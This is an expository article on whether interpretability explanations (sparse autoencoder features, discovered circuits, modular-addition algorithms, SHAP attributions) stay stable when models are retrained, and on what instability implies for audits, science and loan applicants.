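By this definition, the two dictionaries shared 42 per cent of their features. Dictionaries of 131,072 features trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, shared 30 per cent. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight.

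Many unmatched features were still interpretable. Paulo and Belrose generated a description of each feature and scored how well the description predicted which texts would activate it. Shared features scored higher on average, but some unmatched ones also scored well. One that activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases scored 0.865. Its partner in the other dictionary activated on characters inside longer words, and the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.10.

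### Why the rates differ

Two later studies found much higher rates. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, compared autoencoders trained with different seeds on a Gemini embedding model, which turns each text into a single list of numbers. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, used a dictionary of just 15 features to sort the sentences in a model's written reasoning into types. Across five training seeds, pairs of runs shared an average of 14 of the 15 features.

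| Study | Model explained | Features in dictionary | Shared across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venhoff and colleagues | Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | 15 | 93.3% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embedding | 512 | 91.8% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embedding | 4,096 | 87.0% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embedding | 32,768 | 54.5% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | 30% |

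Dictionary size probably explains much of the difference. A small dictionary has room only for the patterns that account for most of the activity, and these appear in nearly every run. A large one also has room for some of the many rare patterns, but each reduces the error only slightly, so different runs can learn different ones. As dictionaries grow, the percentage of features shared across runs falls, but the number still rises, from 470 to 3,564 to 17,856 in the Gemini experiments.

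The matching rules also differ. Peng and colleagues compared only decoder directions and looked for the largest possible number of pairs above 0.7. This is easier to satisfy than agreement on both encoder and decoder, so the two results for 32,768 features are not directly comparable. The three studies also explain different activity, one for single tokens (words or parts of words), another for whole sentences and the third for whole texts.

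The overlap also depends on training choices. Paulo and Belrose found that letting more features be active at once reduced it, while longer training increased it. An older design, which penalises total activation, gave more stable features than TopK even at the same sparsity. The 30 per cent figure therefore describes one setup, not sparse autoencoders in general. Good performance does not guarantee agreement between runs either. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is subtitled "Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility".

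### Arbitrary features or partial descriptions

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activity, not a complete list of the features the model really uses. That could mean that the features are largely arbitrary, or that each dictionary correctly describes some of the features the model uses.

An example from Peng and colleagues shows how two different dictionaries can both be right. Suppose a model represents a text about dogs by adding a "pet" direction and a "dog" direction, and a text about cats by adding "pet" and "cat". A dictionary with three features can list pet, dog and cat separately, while one with two features can list pet + dog and pet + cat. Both reproduce the activity exactly, but the smaller one has no feature that responds to all pets, so someone who saw only that dictionary might conclude that the model has no general concept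 of a pet.

Peng and colleagues also prove a theorem that limits how arbitrary a dictionary can be. They assume that the activity is a sum of "atomic" features, with at most K active for any text, that the features' directions are distinct enough to recover the activations, and that the texts thoroughly cover the possible combinations of features. Under these assumptions, any dictionary of the same size that reproduces the activity exactly with at most K features per text must be the atomic one, perhaps in a different order. No exact dictionary can use fewer features per text, and a smaller one must use at least 2K for some texts.

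A second theorem covers dictionaries too small to hold every atomic feature, as real ones probably are. If the dictionary has m entries, a sufficiently well-trained autoencoder recovers every feature whose frequency is at least a constant times the combined frequency of all features outside the m most common. Common features should therefore reappear in every run while rare ones vary. But the guarantee is weak. If a feature's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the number of features guaranteed to be recovered grows only with the square root of m, so doubling that number takes a dictionary four times as large.

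The experiments fit this account fairly well. In a Gemini dictionary of 4,096 features, 72.6 per cent had a match in all five larger dictionaries, as did 72.7 per cent in a dictionary trained with another seed. In the dictionaries with 16,384 or more features, frequency predicted well which features would persist. When a persistent feature was compared with a non-persistent one, the persistent feature was more frequent about 80 to 92 per cent of the time.

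These results would be hard to explain if the features were arbitrary, but they don't prove that atomic features exist, since all the autoencoders share a design and could share its biases. The rare features remain uncertain, because an unmatched feature might be an accident of training or a real pattern that the other run had no room for.

Some researchers have hoped to list all of a model's features to check, for example, that it will never lie. The seed experiments suggest this will be harder, because if a third of the features in one dictionary are missing from eight others, not finding a worrying feature in any one dictionary is poor evidence that the model lacks it.

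### Circuits found from different prompts

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that reproduces the network's behaviour on some task. To find one, researchers pair each prompt, such as "The book on the table", with a corrupted version, such as "The books on the table". They replace the signal on one connection with its value from the corrupted prompt and measure how far the output shifts from singular verbs towards plural ones. They average these effects over many prompts and keep the connections with the largest averages. Testing every connection this way takes a lot of computation, so most methods estimate the effects from gradients.

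Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated this analysis on three fixed language models, using 100 random resamples of the prompts for each task. They compared circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The average was 0.561, which for two circuits of 100 connections each would mean about 72 in common. They tentatively suggest a minimum of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable, which would mean about 89 in common in the same example.

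Part of this variation comes from the model itself, because a connection can matter more for some prompts than for others. Méloux and colleagues calculated exact effects for GPT-2 small and found that the effect of a typical connection varied between prompts by about half its average size. The gradient estimates were noisier, often varying by more than their average. Averaging over 100 prompts would reduce the uncertainty to about 5 per cent of the average for the exact effects and to at least 10 per cent for gradient estimates that vary this much. But when a cut-off determines which connections are included, even small differences can change the selection, as they do for lists of top features.

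The choice of method can matter more than the choice of prompts. On a task about comparing years, two settings of the same family of methods gave circuits of 28 and 10 connections for one Llama model. They shared only three connections, yet each circuit's output differed from the full model's on about a fifth of the prompts. Checking how well the circuits reproduce the model's behaviour would therefore give almost no reason to prefer either.

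Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace some of the instability to the scoring formula. The leading method, EAP-IG, moves the input gradually from the corrupted prompt to the original. It then multiplies the total change in a connection's activity by the average gradient along the way. Suppose the activity rises by 1 in the first half of the path and then stays constant, while the gradient is 4 in the first half and 0 in the second. The connection contributes 1 × 4 = 4 to the output, but the formula gives 1 × 2 = 2. Their replacement, CEAP, multiplies the change in activity at each step by the gradient at that step, which gives 4. Across samples of 1,000 prompts, CEAP's circuits overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's, and often more.

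Rewording a prompt still affects which circuit is found, even with a better formula. When Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each prompt in GPT-2 small, the sentence templates for verb agreement fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits in the same group and hardly any across groups. They conclude that the model itself uses different circuits for different phrasings of what people regard as one task. If so, a circuit averaged over all the templates may mix several mechanisms.

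Méloux and colleagues found that paraphrasing prompts changed circuits fairly little, with an average Jaccard index of 0.799. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Méloux and colleagues compared circuits averaged over whole datasets and did not paraphrase the verb-agreement prompts.

Even a stable circuit can appear to fail badly on particular prompts. The usual score divides the circuit's effect by the full model's effect and measures how far the ratio is from 1. If the model's effect is 0.50 and the circuit's is 0.40, the score is 0.2. If the model's effect is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.11, the gap is still 0.10, but the score is 10. Wu and colleagues show that most extreme scores come from prompts where the model's own effect is close to zero, and do not indicate that the circuit lacks something important.

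### How many explanations fit one network

More prompts and better estimates would not help if several circuits fit the same network equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One of them computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. There are several ways to do this:

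- (a or b) and not (a and b)
- (a and not b) or (b and not a)

The two formulas have different intermediate steps. When both inputs are true, both bracketed terms are true in the first formula and false in the second. One might therefore expect that looking inside a network would show which formula it uses.

In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit had an average of 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. They found 159 mappings, including some for each algorithm, that passed every intervention test, meaning that changing the neurons always had the effect expected under the algorithm.

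These counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because Méloux and colleagues treat the same algorithm in two different places as two incompatible explanations, and a network with spare neurons may well contain several working copies. The number of explanations also fell when they trained a network on several logic gates at once, which probably left less spare capacity. Cases where two different algorithms both pass the test are harder to dismiss. Either the network carries out both in parallel, or the test accepts algorithms that the network does not use.

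In later work on language models, Méloux and colleagues distinguish this problem from instability caused by too few prompts or poor estimates. Researchers can reduce that kind of instability.

### Two ways to add on a clock

None of these experiments retrained the model to see whether its internal workings changed. The best-known work that does this uses modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, so that 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add numbers from 0 to 58 in this way and found two different algorithms among those with perfect accuracy.

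Both algorithms place the numbers around a circle, with the number t at the angle wt. The Clock algorithm adds the two angles. It does this with trigonometric identities such as

cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb),

which require the network to multiply its inputs. It then gives each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is highest when c is the correct sum.

The Pizza algorithm instead finds the midpoint between the two numbers. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, so the network only needs to work out which line the midpoint is on. This requires absolute values but no multiplication, and gives the score

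|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor makes the score depend on the distance between the two inputs. On a 12-hour clock, 7 + 6 and 10 + 3 both equal 1. The Clock algorithm gives the correct answer a score of 1 for both sums. The Pizza algorithm gives it 0.97 for 7 + 6 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3, because 10 and 3 are further apart on the clock. For 1 + 7, the two numbers are directly opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle and every answer scores 0. Networks compensate by combining several circles with different spacings. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a Pizza network to one circle, it got 33 per cent of the sums right, and with three circles it got 91 per cent.

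The Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in this network's outputs, compared with 75 per cent for the Clock formula. It could therefore be correct to explain one network as a Clock and another as a Pizza, even though they give the same answers.

However, the difference came mainly from the networks' architecture, not from a new seed. The Pizza network had a fixed attention mechanism (the part of a language model that combines information from different positions), while the Clock network could learn its attention. Zhong and colleagues found that the strength of attention and the width of the network largely determined which algorithm appeared, though the starting weights can matter too. Many networks used neither algorithm, and only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles at all.

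Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the two networks are fundamentally different. They analysed 703 trained networks, treating all the neurons that respond to the same circle as one group. Whether attention was fixed or learned, these groups represented the two numbers in almost the same way, as the sum of two points on a circle, which is the Pizza arrangement. They found it even in the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published, where two dimensions captured more than 99 per cent of the variation in the group's activity. They conclude that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

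Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues looked mainly at the first layer of neurons after attention, while Zhong and colleagues also compared outputs and gradients. In the published networks, the Pizza network's output for the correct answer depended strongly on the distance between the inputs, while the Clock network's depended on it much less. Networks can share a representation in one layer and still use it somewhat differently afterwards.

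The differences almost disappear at a more abstract level. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), both kinds of network carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By this theorem, for example, the remainders after dividing by 3 and by 4 are enough to identify any number from 0 to 11. If they are 1 and 2, the number must be 10. In the networks, one group of neurons supports answers about four apart and other groups support answers at different spacings, so only the correct answer gets strong support from all of them.

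Whether retraining changes an explanation therefore depends on how detailed the explanation is. In 2023, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues found that networks trained on related tasks all learned circuits from one family, but which ones each network learned was arbitrary. The explanation that a network combines several circles would probably survive retraining, but a list of the particular circles might not.

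### Recurrence in language models

Large language models are expensive to retrain, so there is much less evidence about them. In 2024, Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 models trained with different random seeds. Only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons had counterparts in the other models that consistently activated on the same text, and those neurons usually had a clear interpretation. The models may still have learned the same concepts, since each could spread a concept over its neurons in a different way.

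Sparse autoencoders offer a way around this problem. Peng and colleagues compared dictionaries of 131,072 features from two embedding models, Nemotron and a member of the Gemini family. The models' activations have different numbers of dimensions, so the features' directions cannot be compared. Instead, they matched features by how closely their activations correlated over the same texts. About 11,000 features, or 8 per cent, had a match with a correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000 had one of at least 0.5. The matches included features for mechanical bearings, trade tariffs and comments in computer code.

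Specific features recur even though the two models differ in much more than their random seed. But both autoencoders learned from nearly the same texts, so some of the matches may reflect subjects that are common in those texts and that any good representation of them would separate.

### The same behaviour from different internals

Suraj Srinivas, in *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*, argues that efforts to explain a network's internals have a weak foundation, because training rewards a network for its outputs and many different internal structures can produce the same outputs. For example, one network could store an income x as h = x and output 2h, while another could store it as h = −3x and output −(2/3)h. Both output 2x, so no input would distinguish them. Srinivas points out that a more complicated reversible transformation could make the stored values unintelligible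 without changing the network's behaviour.

As a partial reply, the theory of Peng and colleagues suggests that the features need not be arbitrary even if the coordinates are. If the activity is a sparse sum of features, a reversible linear transformation changes the direction of each feature but not which texts activate it. Comparing directions would therefore make the two dictionaries look unrelated, but comparing activations would show that they contain the same features. The sparsity requirement can still identify the features as long as their new directions remain distinct enough.

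This reply depends on the activity having a sparse, linear structure, which a sufficiently complicated transformation would destroy. Srinivas considers this structure accidental and thinks it is unwise to rely on it. The recurring features in Gemini and Nemotron suggest that the structure is not entirely accidental, though they make up only a minority of each dictionary.

Srinivas would prefer to train networks so that their internals are less arbitrary, for example by making them smoother. Wu and colleagues examined a related approach, language models trained to have mostly zero weights, which other researchers had shown to have smaller circuits. These models still used different circuits for different phrasings of one task. Those circuits overlapped more in models with more zero weights, but so did circuits for unrelated tasks. The models may therefore have been reusing the same few components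 for many purposes instead of learning one general method.

### What interventions can establish

A researcher can test a feature by adding its direction to the model's activations, or removing it, and seeing how the output changes. If the output changes as expected, the feature has a causal effect in that model. The result doesn't depend on whether another autoencoder would have found the same feature.

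A real effect can still be misinterpreted. In the pet example, suppose the output depends only on the "pet" direction, so that adding pet raises it by 1 and adding dog or cat changes nothing. The two-feature dictionary contains pet + dog, and adding that feature also raises the output by 1. A researcher who had labelled that feature "dogs" would wrongly conclude that the model responds to dogs. Adding the dog direction alone would reveal the mistake, but that direction is in the other dictionary. Comparing several dictionaries helps because their differences suggest which interventions to try next.

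A stable feature may also have little effect on a model's behaviour. Venhoff and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders find directions that explain variation in a model's activity, which may not be the directions that control its behaviour. They used their small dictionaries to identify types of reasoning step in models trained to reason at length. For each type, they trained a separate direction to produce such steps in the original base model. Adding these directions at the right moments recovered about 76 per cent of the performance gap between the base model and the reasoning model when the reasoning model was trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11 per cent when it was trained on another model's written solutions. The dictionaries for both kinds of reasoning model were of similar quality. The directions could vary between training runs, so Venhoff and colleagues trained three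 sets for each model and kept the one that worked best on held-out problems.

Interventions can also fail to generalise within a single model. Wu and colleagues found a circuit on one prompt and used it to encourage plural verbs on another, but the model became more likely to choose a singular verb. An engineer who wants to control a deployed model therefore needs to test the intervention on the range of phrasings that users will enter, even if the feature or circuit is stable across seeds.

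Intervention tests are weakest as evidence for a unique algorithm, since two different algorithms passed them in the XOR network. Interventions may also activate pathways that a network doesn't normally use, which would misrepresent how it works. According to Méloux and colleagues, defenders of one such method reply that its explanations still let people predict and manipulate the model. That defence is reasonable if the purpose is control, but less satisfactory if the purpose is to understand how the network produces its answers when nobody intervenes.

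## What an unstable explanation is and is not evidence for

Researchers draw opposite conclusions when explanations change after retraining. Gan and colleagues treat stability as a prerequisite for reliability, so they distrust explanations that vary. They rarely know the true explanation, so they test for stability instead. In *An Initial Study of Machine Learning Underspecification*, Hinns, Fan and colleagues assume the explanations are right and use the variation among them to measure how much the models differ.

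Brunet and colleagues accept that faithful explanations should vary when models do, so stability cannot be a general requirement for explaining a single model. But they still worry about how this variation affects loan applicants. A faithful explanation may be of little use, or even harmful, to an applicant who acts on it unless the lender guarantees how long it will keep using the model.

### Using explanations to measure underspecification

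Hinns and colleagues illustrate their approach with eight strings of five bits, half of them labelled positive. The second, third and fifth bits are 1 in every positive string and 0 in every negative one, so three simple rules, one for each of these bits, fit equally well. Four more strings contradict two of the rules and leave only the one based on the second bit. The extra data reduces both the number of suitable models and the number of explanations.

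They then studied COVID-19 transmission in 12 regions of the United Kingdom. Each of the 3,937 records described one region on one day, using 25 features such as infection numbers and how long each control measure had been in force. The task was to predict whether each infected person passed the virus to at least one other person on average. They drew random groups of 100 to 3,500 records, trained 100 random forests on each group, and ranked each forest's features by SHAP.

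Kendall's rank correlation between two rankings is the share of feature pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. With 25 features there are 300 pairs, so two rankings that agree on 270 of them have a correlation of 0.8. The average correlation between the forests' rankings rose as the groups got larger. On four other datasets, it also rose with sample size before levelling off.

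We would expect this if more data leaves fewer suitable models. But accuracy also rose with sample size, so the forests trained on small groups were worse as well as more varied. The published formula also sums positive and negative attributions before ranking the features. For a linear model explained against its own dataset, each feature's attributions would cancel exactly and the ranking would be meaningless. Cancellation is less complete for random forests, but it could still make their rankings less stable than their actual reliance on the features.

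Hinns and colleagues state their core assumption that two models have the same inductive bias (a preference for some ways of generalising over others) if they give the same explanation for a prediction. The lender's models, 2·x1 and 2·x2, are a counterexample because observational SHAP gives them the same explanation, although they generalise differently to applicants whose two incomes differ. Training with a squared penalty would also produce perfect agreement, but only because the penalty, rather than the data, determines the model.

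### How far a change should lower trust in the explainer

How strongly a change counts against an explainer depends on how likely a faithful explainer would have been to change too. In a hypothetical example, an engineer starts with a probability of 0.7 that her explainer is faithful. She expects its explanation to change after retraining with probability 0.5 if it is faithful, because retrained models often differ, and 0.8 if it is not. When the explanation does change, Bayes' rule gives a new probability of

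(0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.35/0.59 ≈ 0.59.

She should therefore trust the explainer only a little less than before. But suppose she already knows that the two models compute nearly the same function. A faithful explainer would then rarely change its answer, so she might put the probability of a change at 0.05 if the explainer is faithful and 0.6 if it isn't. The same observation now lowers her confidence in the explainer to 0.16.

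| What she knows about the models | Chance of change if faithful | Chance of change if not | Confidence after a change | Confidence after no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| They compute nearly the same function | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.85 |
| They work very differently | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.79 | 0.23 |

If the original and perturbed models work very differently, a change in the explanation slightly raises a reader's confidence in it, while an explanation that stays the same should make the reader suspicious. Tests that replace a network's weights with random ones rely on the same reasoning.

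The engineer needs to be careful about what counts as "nearly the same function". The lender's two models agree on every past applicant but disagree on the artificial inputs that SHAP creates, so the probabilities in the second row would be wrong for them. Those probabilities would also be wrong for a gradient explainer, because a change in the function too small to noticeably affect any prediction can still reverse a gradient.

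She also shouldn't repeat the calculation for every applicant as if each were new evidence. With the probabilities in the first row, repeating it for ten changed explanations would reduce her confidence to about 0.02. But all ten come from the same pair of models and the same explainer, so a single real difference between the models could account for them all.

### Agreement and real patterns

Hancox-Li (2020) argues in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations* that robustness matters to the extent that we want explanations to reveal real patterns in the world. Someone checking the mathematics of the current model may not need robust explanations, but a scientist does. A developer who cares only about predictions may also need them, because a pattern found in just one model is a poor guide to which data to collect for the next version.

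Hancox-Li calls an explanation robust if several methods that are at least partly independent produce it. The argument for this kind of robustness comes from the philosophy of science. An error at any step can undermine a result that only one method supports, but a result that several independent methods support is unreliable only if all of them are wrong. For example, if three independent methods each have a 0.2 chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.2³, or 0.008.

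It is unclear whether retrained models count as independent methods, a question Hancox-Li raises in a footnote and leaves for future work. Networks that differ only in their seed share their data, features, architecture and loss. Suppose each network still has a 0.2 chance of being wrong, including a 0.15 chance that a flaw in the data misleads every network. The chance that all three are wrong is then just over 0.15, and training a hundred networks would barely reduce it.

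*Derivational Robustness and Independence*, which discusses the same argument for scientific models in general, concedes that full independence isn't credible. It argues that agreement can still raise confidence gradually, but that high confidence requires showing that every false assumption is independent. This seems right for retraining too. An explanation that survives a change of seed probably doesn't depend on the seed. If it also survives a change of architecture, that rules out more, but the explanation could still come from a flaw in the shared data.

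Disagreement can support a firmer conclusion, because the inference doesn't require the runs to be independent. Suppose 60 of 100 runs indicate that the application form predicts repayment better than the tax record, and the other 40 indicate the reverse. Both can't be true of the world, so at least 40 of the explanations are wrong as claims about it, though all 100 could accurately describe the models they came from. Gan and colleagues' prerequisite is therefore much more reasonable for claims about the world than for claims about a particular model.

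Some conflicts between explanations disappear when the claim is less specific, for example when it is about income rather than one record of income. Hancox-Li suggests that when features interact in complicated ways, different explanations may be different views of the same phenomenon.

### One model or a training procedure

In a heart-disease example from Molnar and colleagues, the choice of target changed which features ranked as important. They measured how much each feature contributed beyond the others, first in one random forest and then on average over 15 refits. The slope of a segment of the heart trace and the type of chest pain were important in both analyses. Cholesterol and the resting heart trace also ranked highly in the single forest, while sex and a change in the heart trace during exercise ranked highly in the average over refits.

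In both analyses, only the slope and the type of chest pain had confidence intervals that excluded zero, so the analyses disagreed about features whose importance was uncertain anyway. The two kinds of interval measure different things. The interval for one forest covers only the uncertainty in calculating that forest's importance scores. With enough test data, it would become very narrow even if another training sample would give a very different forest.

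The interval for the procedure also covers variation between refits, but the refits overlap because they all draw on the same records. Molnar and colleagues therefore multiply the variance between refits by

1/m + n2/n1,

where m is the number of refits, n1 is the number of training records and n2 is the number of records used to measure importance. Without the correction, the factor would be 1/m. With 15 refits and 63.2 per cent of the data used for training, the correction raises the factor from 0.07 to 0.65 and makes the interval about three times as wide.

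In simulations with random forests refitted on bootstrap samples, uncorrected 95 per cent intervals for importance contained the procedure's true average only 41–47 per cent of the time, compared with 89–94 per cent for corrected intervals. For linear models, the correction raised coverage from 25–31 per cent to 67–81 per cent, which is still too low. Molnar and colleagues recommend about 15 refits, because more refits narrow the interval without adding information about the population.

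Training with different seeds gives better evidence about the training procedure than about the world. With the data fixed, each new seed gives an independent draw from the models that the procedure can produce. These draws can test claims that the procedure produces a certain mechanism, such as the Clock algorithm for modular addition. One run without the mechanism refutes the claim that the procedure always produces it, provided that the explanation of that run is correct.

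Agreement between a few runs is weak support for such a claim. Suppose a researcher looks at five runs and finds the mechanism in all of them. Even if 45 per cent of all possible runs lacked it, this would happen about one time in twenty, since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. By the same calculation, finding it in all of 20 runs is compatible with 14 per cent of possible runs lacking it, and lowering that figure to 5 per cent takes 59 runs. The count also depends on how reliably the researcher's method identifies the mechanism. In the small XOR networks, two different algorithms passed the same tests, so a researcher looking for either could have reported finding it.

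### Uncertainty about the true model's explanation

Claims about the world need more than an average over refits. *But Are You Sure?* (Marx, Park and colleagues, 2023) supports them with an uncertainty set, a range of explanations that should contain the true model's explanation with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent.

By the true model, they mean the one that gives the actual probability of each outcome for every combination of features. They assume that the chosen class contains this model, and that the loss is lowest when a model reports the true probabilities. They then offer three methods:

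- The frequentist method needs a bound ε on the difference between training loss and expected loss for every model in the class. The true model's training loss can then be at most 2ε above the lowest training loss, so the method reports the range of explanations among all models within that margin.
- The Bayesian method needs a prior, which gives the probability of each model before anyone sees the data. It draws models from the probabilities updated by the data, explains each one, and reports the middle 95 per cent of the explanations.
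- The conformal method also needs a prior but avoids the update, which is often impractical for neural networks. It draws imaginary true models from the prior, simulates outcomes from each, trains a new model on them, and measures how far the trained model's explanation is from the imaginary truth. The typical size of these errors determines the width of the range around the real model's explanation.

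The frequentist method amounts to taking a Rashomon set and choosing its margin by theory.

Marx and colleagues compared these methods with simple refitting on simulated data. Each dataset had 100 records and three features, two of which had a correlation of 0.99. The target was to include the true average size of each feature's Shapley values 95 per cent of the time.

| Method | How often the range included the truth | Average width |
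|---|---|---|
| Simple refitting | 51% | 0.25 |
| Frequentist | 100% | 3.93 |
| Bayesian | 95% | 0.97 |
| Conformal | 96% | 1.05 |

Refitting gave by far the narrowest ranges, but they missed the true value about half the time. One likely reason is that the squared penalty used to fit the models splits the weight between two near-duplicate features. If only one of them matters, every refit understates its importance.

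The better methods depend on their assumptions. When Marx and colleagues gave the Bayesian method a prior with the wrong mean, its coverage fell to 75 per cent, while the conformal method's coverage rose to 99 per cent with slightly wider ranges. The frequentist method needs no prior, but its ranges were about four times as wide as those of the other two.

No method can identify a single true model if several fit the data equally well. For the lender's two identical incomes, an accurate range for the form's attribution would have to include its value in every one of those models.

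Marx and colleagues also caution that even the true model's explanation need not describe causes. It would show which features help predict repayment, but not whether changing one of them would make a borrower more likely to repay.

### What an average describes

Averaging the SHAP explanations of several models gives the explanation of the averaged model, but this doesn't hold for importance measures based on prediction error. Suppose half of all training runs return 2·x1 and half return 2·x2. In the earlier example with a noisy outcome, these models have a reliance on x1 of 9 and 1, which averages to 5. The averaged model, x1 + x2, has a reliance on x1 of only 3.

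The value 5 describes the procedure, since it is the average reliance of the models that training produces. The value 3 describes the averaged model and would be relevant if the lender deployed that model. If the lender deploys 2·x1, the right value for an audit is 9.

For claims about the world, Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, argue that it is usually better to average the models first and then explain the result. One of the measures they study is LOCO, short for "leave one covariate out", which compares the error of a model trained without a feature with that of a model trained with it. Apart from sampling error in the test data,

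estimated importance = true importance + excess error without the feature − excess error with it,

where excess error means error above that of the best possible model.

If a feature's true importance is 0.10, and the excess error is 0.05 without the feature and 0.08 with it, each estimate will be about 0.07. Averaging a hundred such estimates gives a very stable result, but it is still about 0.07, which is too low. Averaging the models' predictions before estimating importance helps because it reduces the excess error itself. According to Paillard and colleagues, averaging B models whose outputs have a correlation of ρ multiplies the error in the estimate by ρ + (1 − ρ)/B. With ten models and a correlation of 0.5, this factor is 0.55, and the estimate rises to about 0.084.

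Averaging the models does not remove errors that all of them share. The formula ignores these errors by assuming they are the same with and without the feature. The advantage also depends on the measure. In simulations, explaining the averaged model gave clearly better estimates for LOCO and for a measure based on Shapley values, but the difference was negligible for a method that resamples a feature's values without retraining.

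Paillard and colleagues also predicted body mass index from blood proteins in 46,382 people, using ten boosted-tree models. The ensemble explained 62 per cent of the variance, while the individual models averaged 54 per cent. The ensemble also gave clearer importance to two proteins that other research had linked to insulin and fat mass. When the researchers instead averaged the individual models' importance scores, the error bars for these proteins largely overlapped zero.

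For a refused applicant, an explanation averaged over other models can only supplement the explanation of the deployed one. Hancox-Li points out that people often take an explanation as a justification, and argues that giving non-experts a single explanation miseducates them when a hundred equally good models would have produced different ones. Experts might already understand that other explanations were possible. Brunet and colleagues similarly ask lenders to be explicit about what an explanation covers.

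### When every run is misleading in the same way

A stable explanation can be faithful and still give a false impression of the world. Suppose repayment depends only on regular pay, which is unrelated to bonuses, but the lender records total pay and bonuses. Every training run would produce a model that subtracts the bonus from total pay, so every explanation would correctly show that a large bonus lowers the score. A reader might conclude that people with large bonuses are worse borrowers, but on average they repay as often as everyone else.

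*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) notes that shuffling a feature can raise a model's error even if the feature alone has no association with the outcome. It also notes that an importance of zero may only mean that the model failed to learn a real association. If every run uses a model class too simple to capture the association, every run will give the feature an importance of zero.

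Gan and colleagues found a result in their own study that was stable but possibly wrong. They reduced gene data from breast cancer patients to a few dimensions and sorted the patients into groups. The groups stayed moderately stable when the researchers varied the data, but their accuracy against the known cancer types was zero. The groups might reflect some other real difference between patients, but their stability was not evidence that they matched the cancer types.

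### Matching the check to the claim

What to do about an unstable explanation depends on the claim and on why several models fit. In addition to statistical and structural causes, *Why are there many equally good models?* lists procedural ones, such as an optimisation algorithm that stops at an inferior solution or a deliberately restricted model class. More records of the same kind should help with statistical causes. Structural causes may require new kinds of data, such as applicants whose two incomes differ, and procedural causes call for changes to the training method.

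| Type of claim | What instability implies | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| An audit finding about a single deployed model | Little by itself, since the explanation may be right about this model | Rerun the explainer on the same model, then change the named features and observe the output |
| Advice to an applicant who may reapply | The advice may fail after the next update, even if it is correct now | Test the advice on retrained models and find out how long the current one will stay in use |
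| What a training procedure usually does | One run is not enough, and the claim should include a frequency | Refit the model, report the spread and look for separate clusters |
| A training method produces a certain mechanism | The method does not always produce it, if the explanations of the conflicting runs are correct | Test the mechanism directly in each run, and ask whether a more general description fits all of them |
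| A feature matters in the world | Explanations that contradict each other cannot all be right | Collect more or different data, try other model classes and calculate an uncertainty set |
| The explainer is unfaithful | Weak evidence, unless the models compute nearly the same function | Compare the models on the inputs that the explainer uses, with its random samples fixed |
| The data do not determine one model | Suggestive evidence, once explainer noise is ruled out | Search for equally accurate models that differ, including ones that ordinary retraining would miss |
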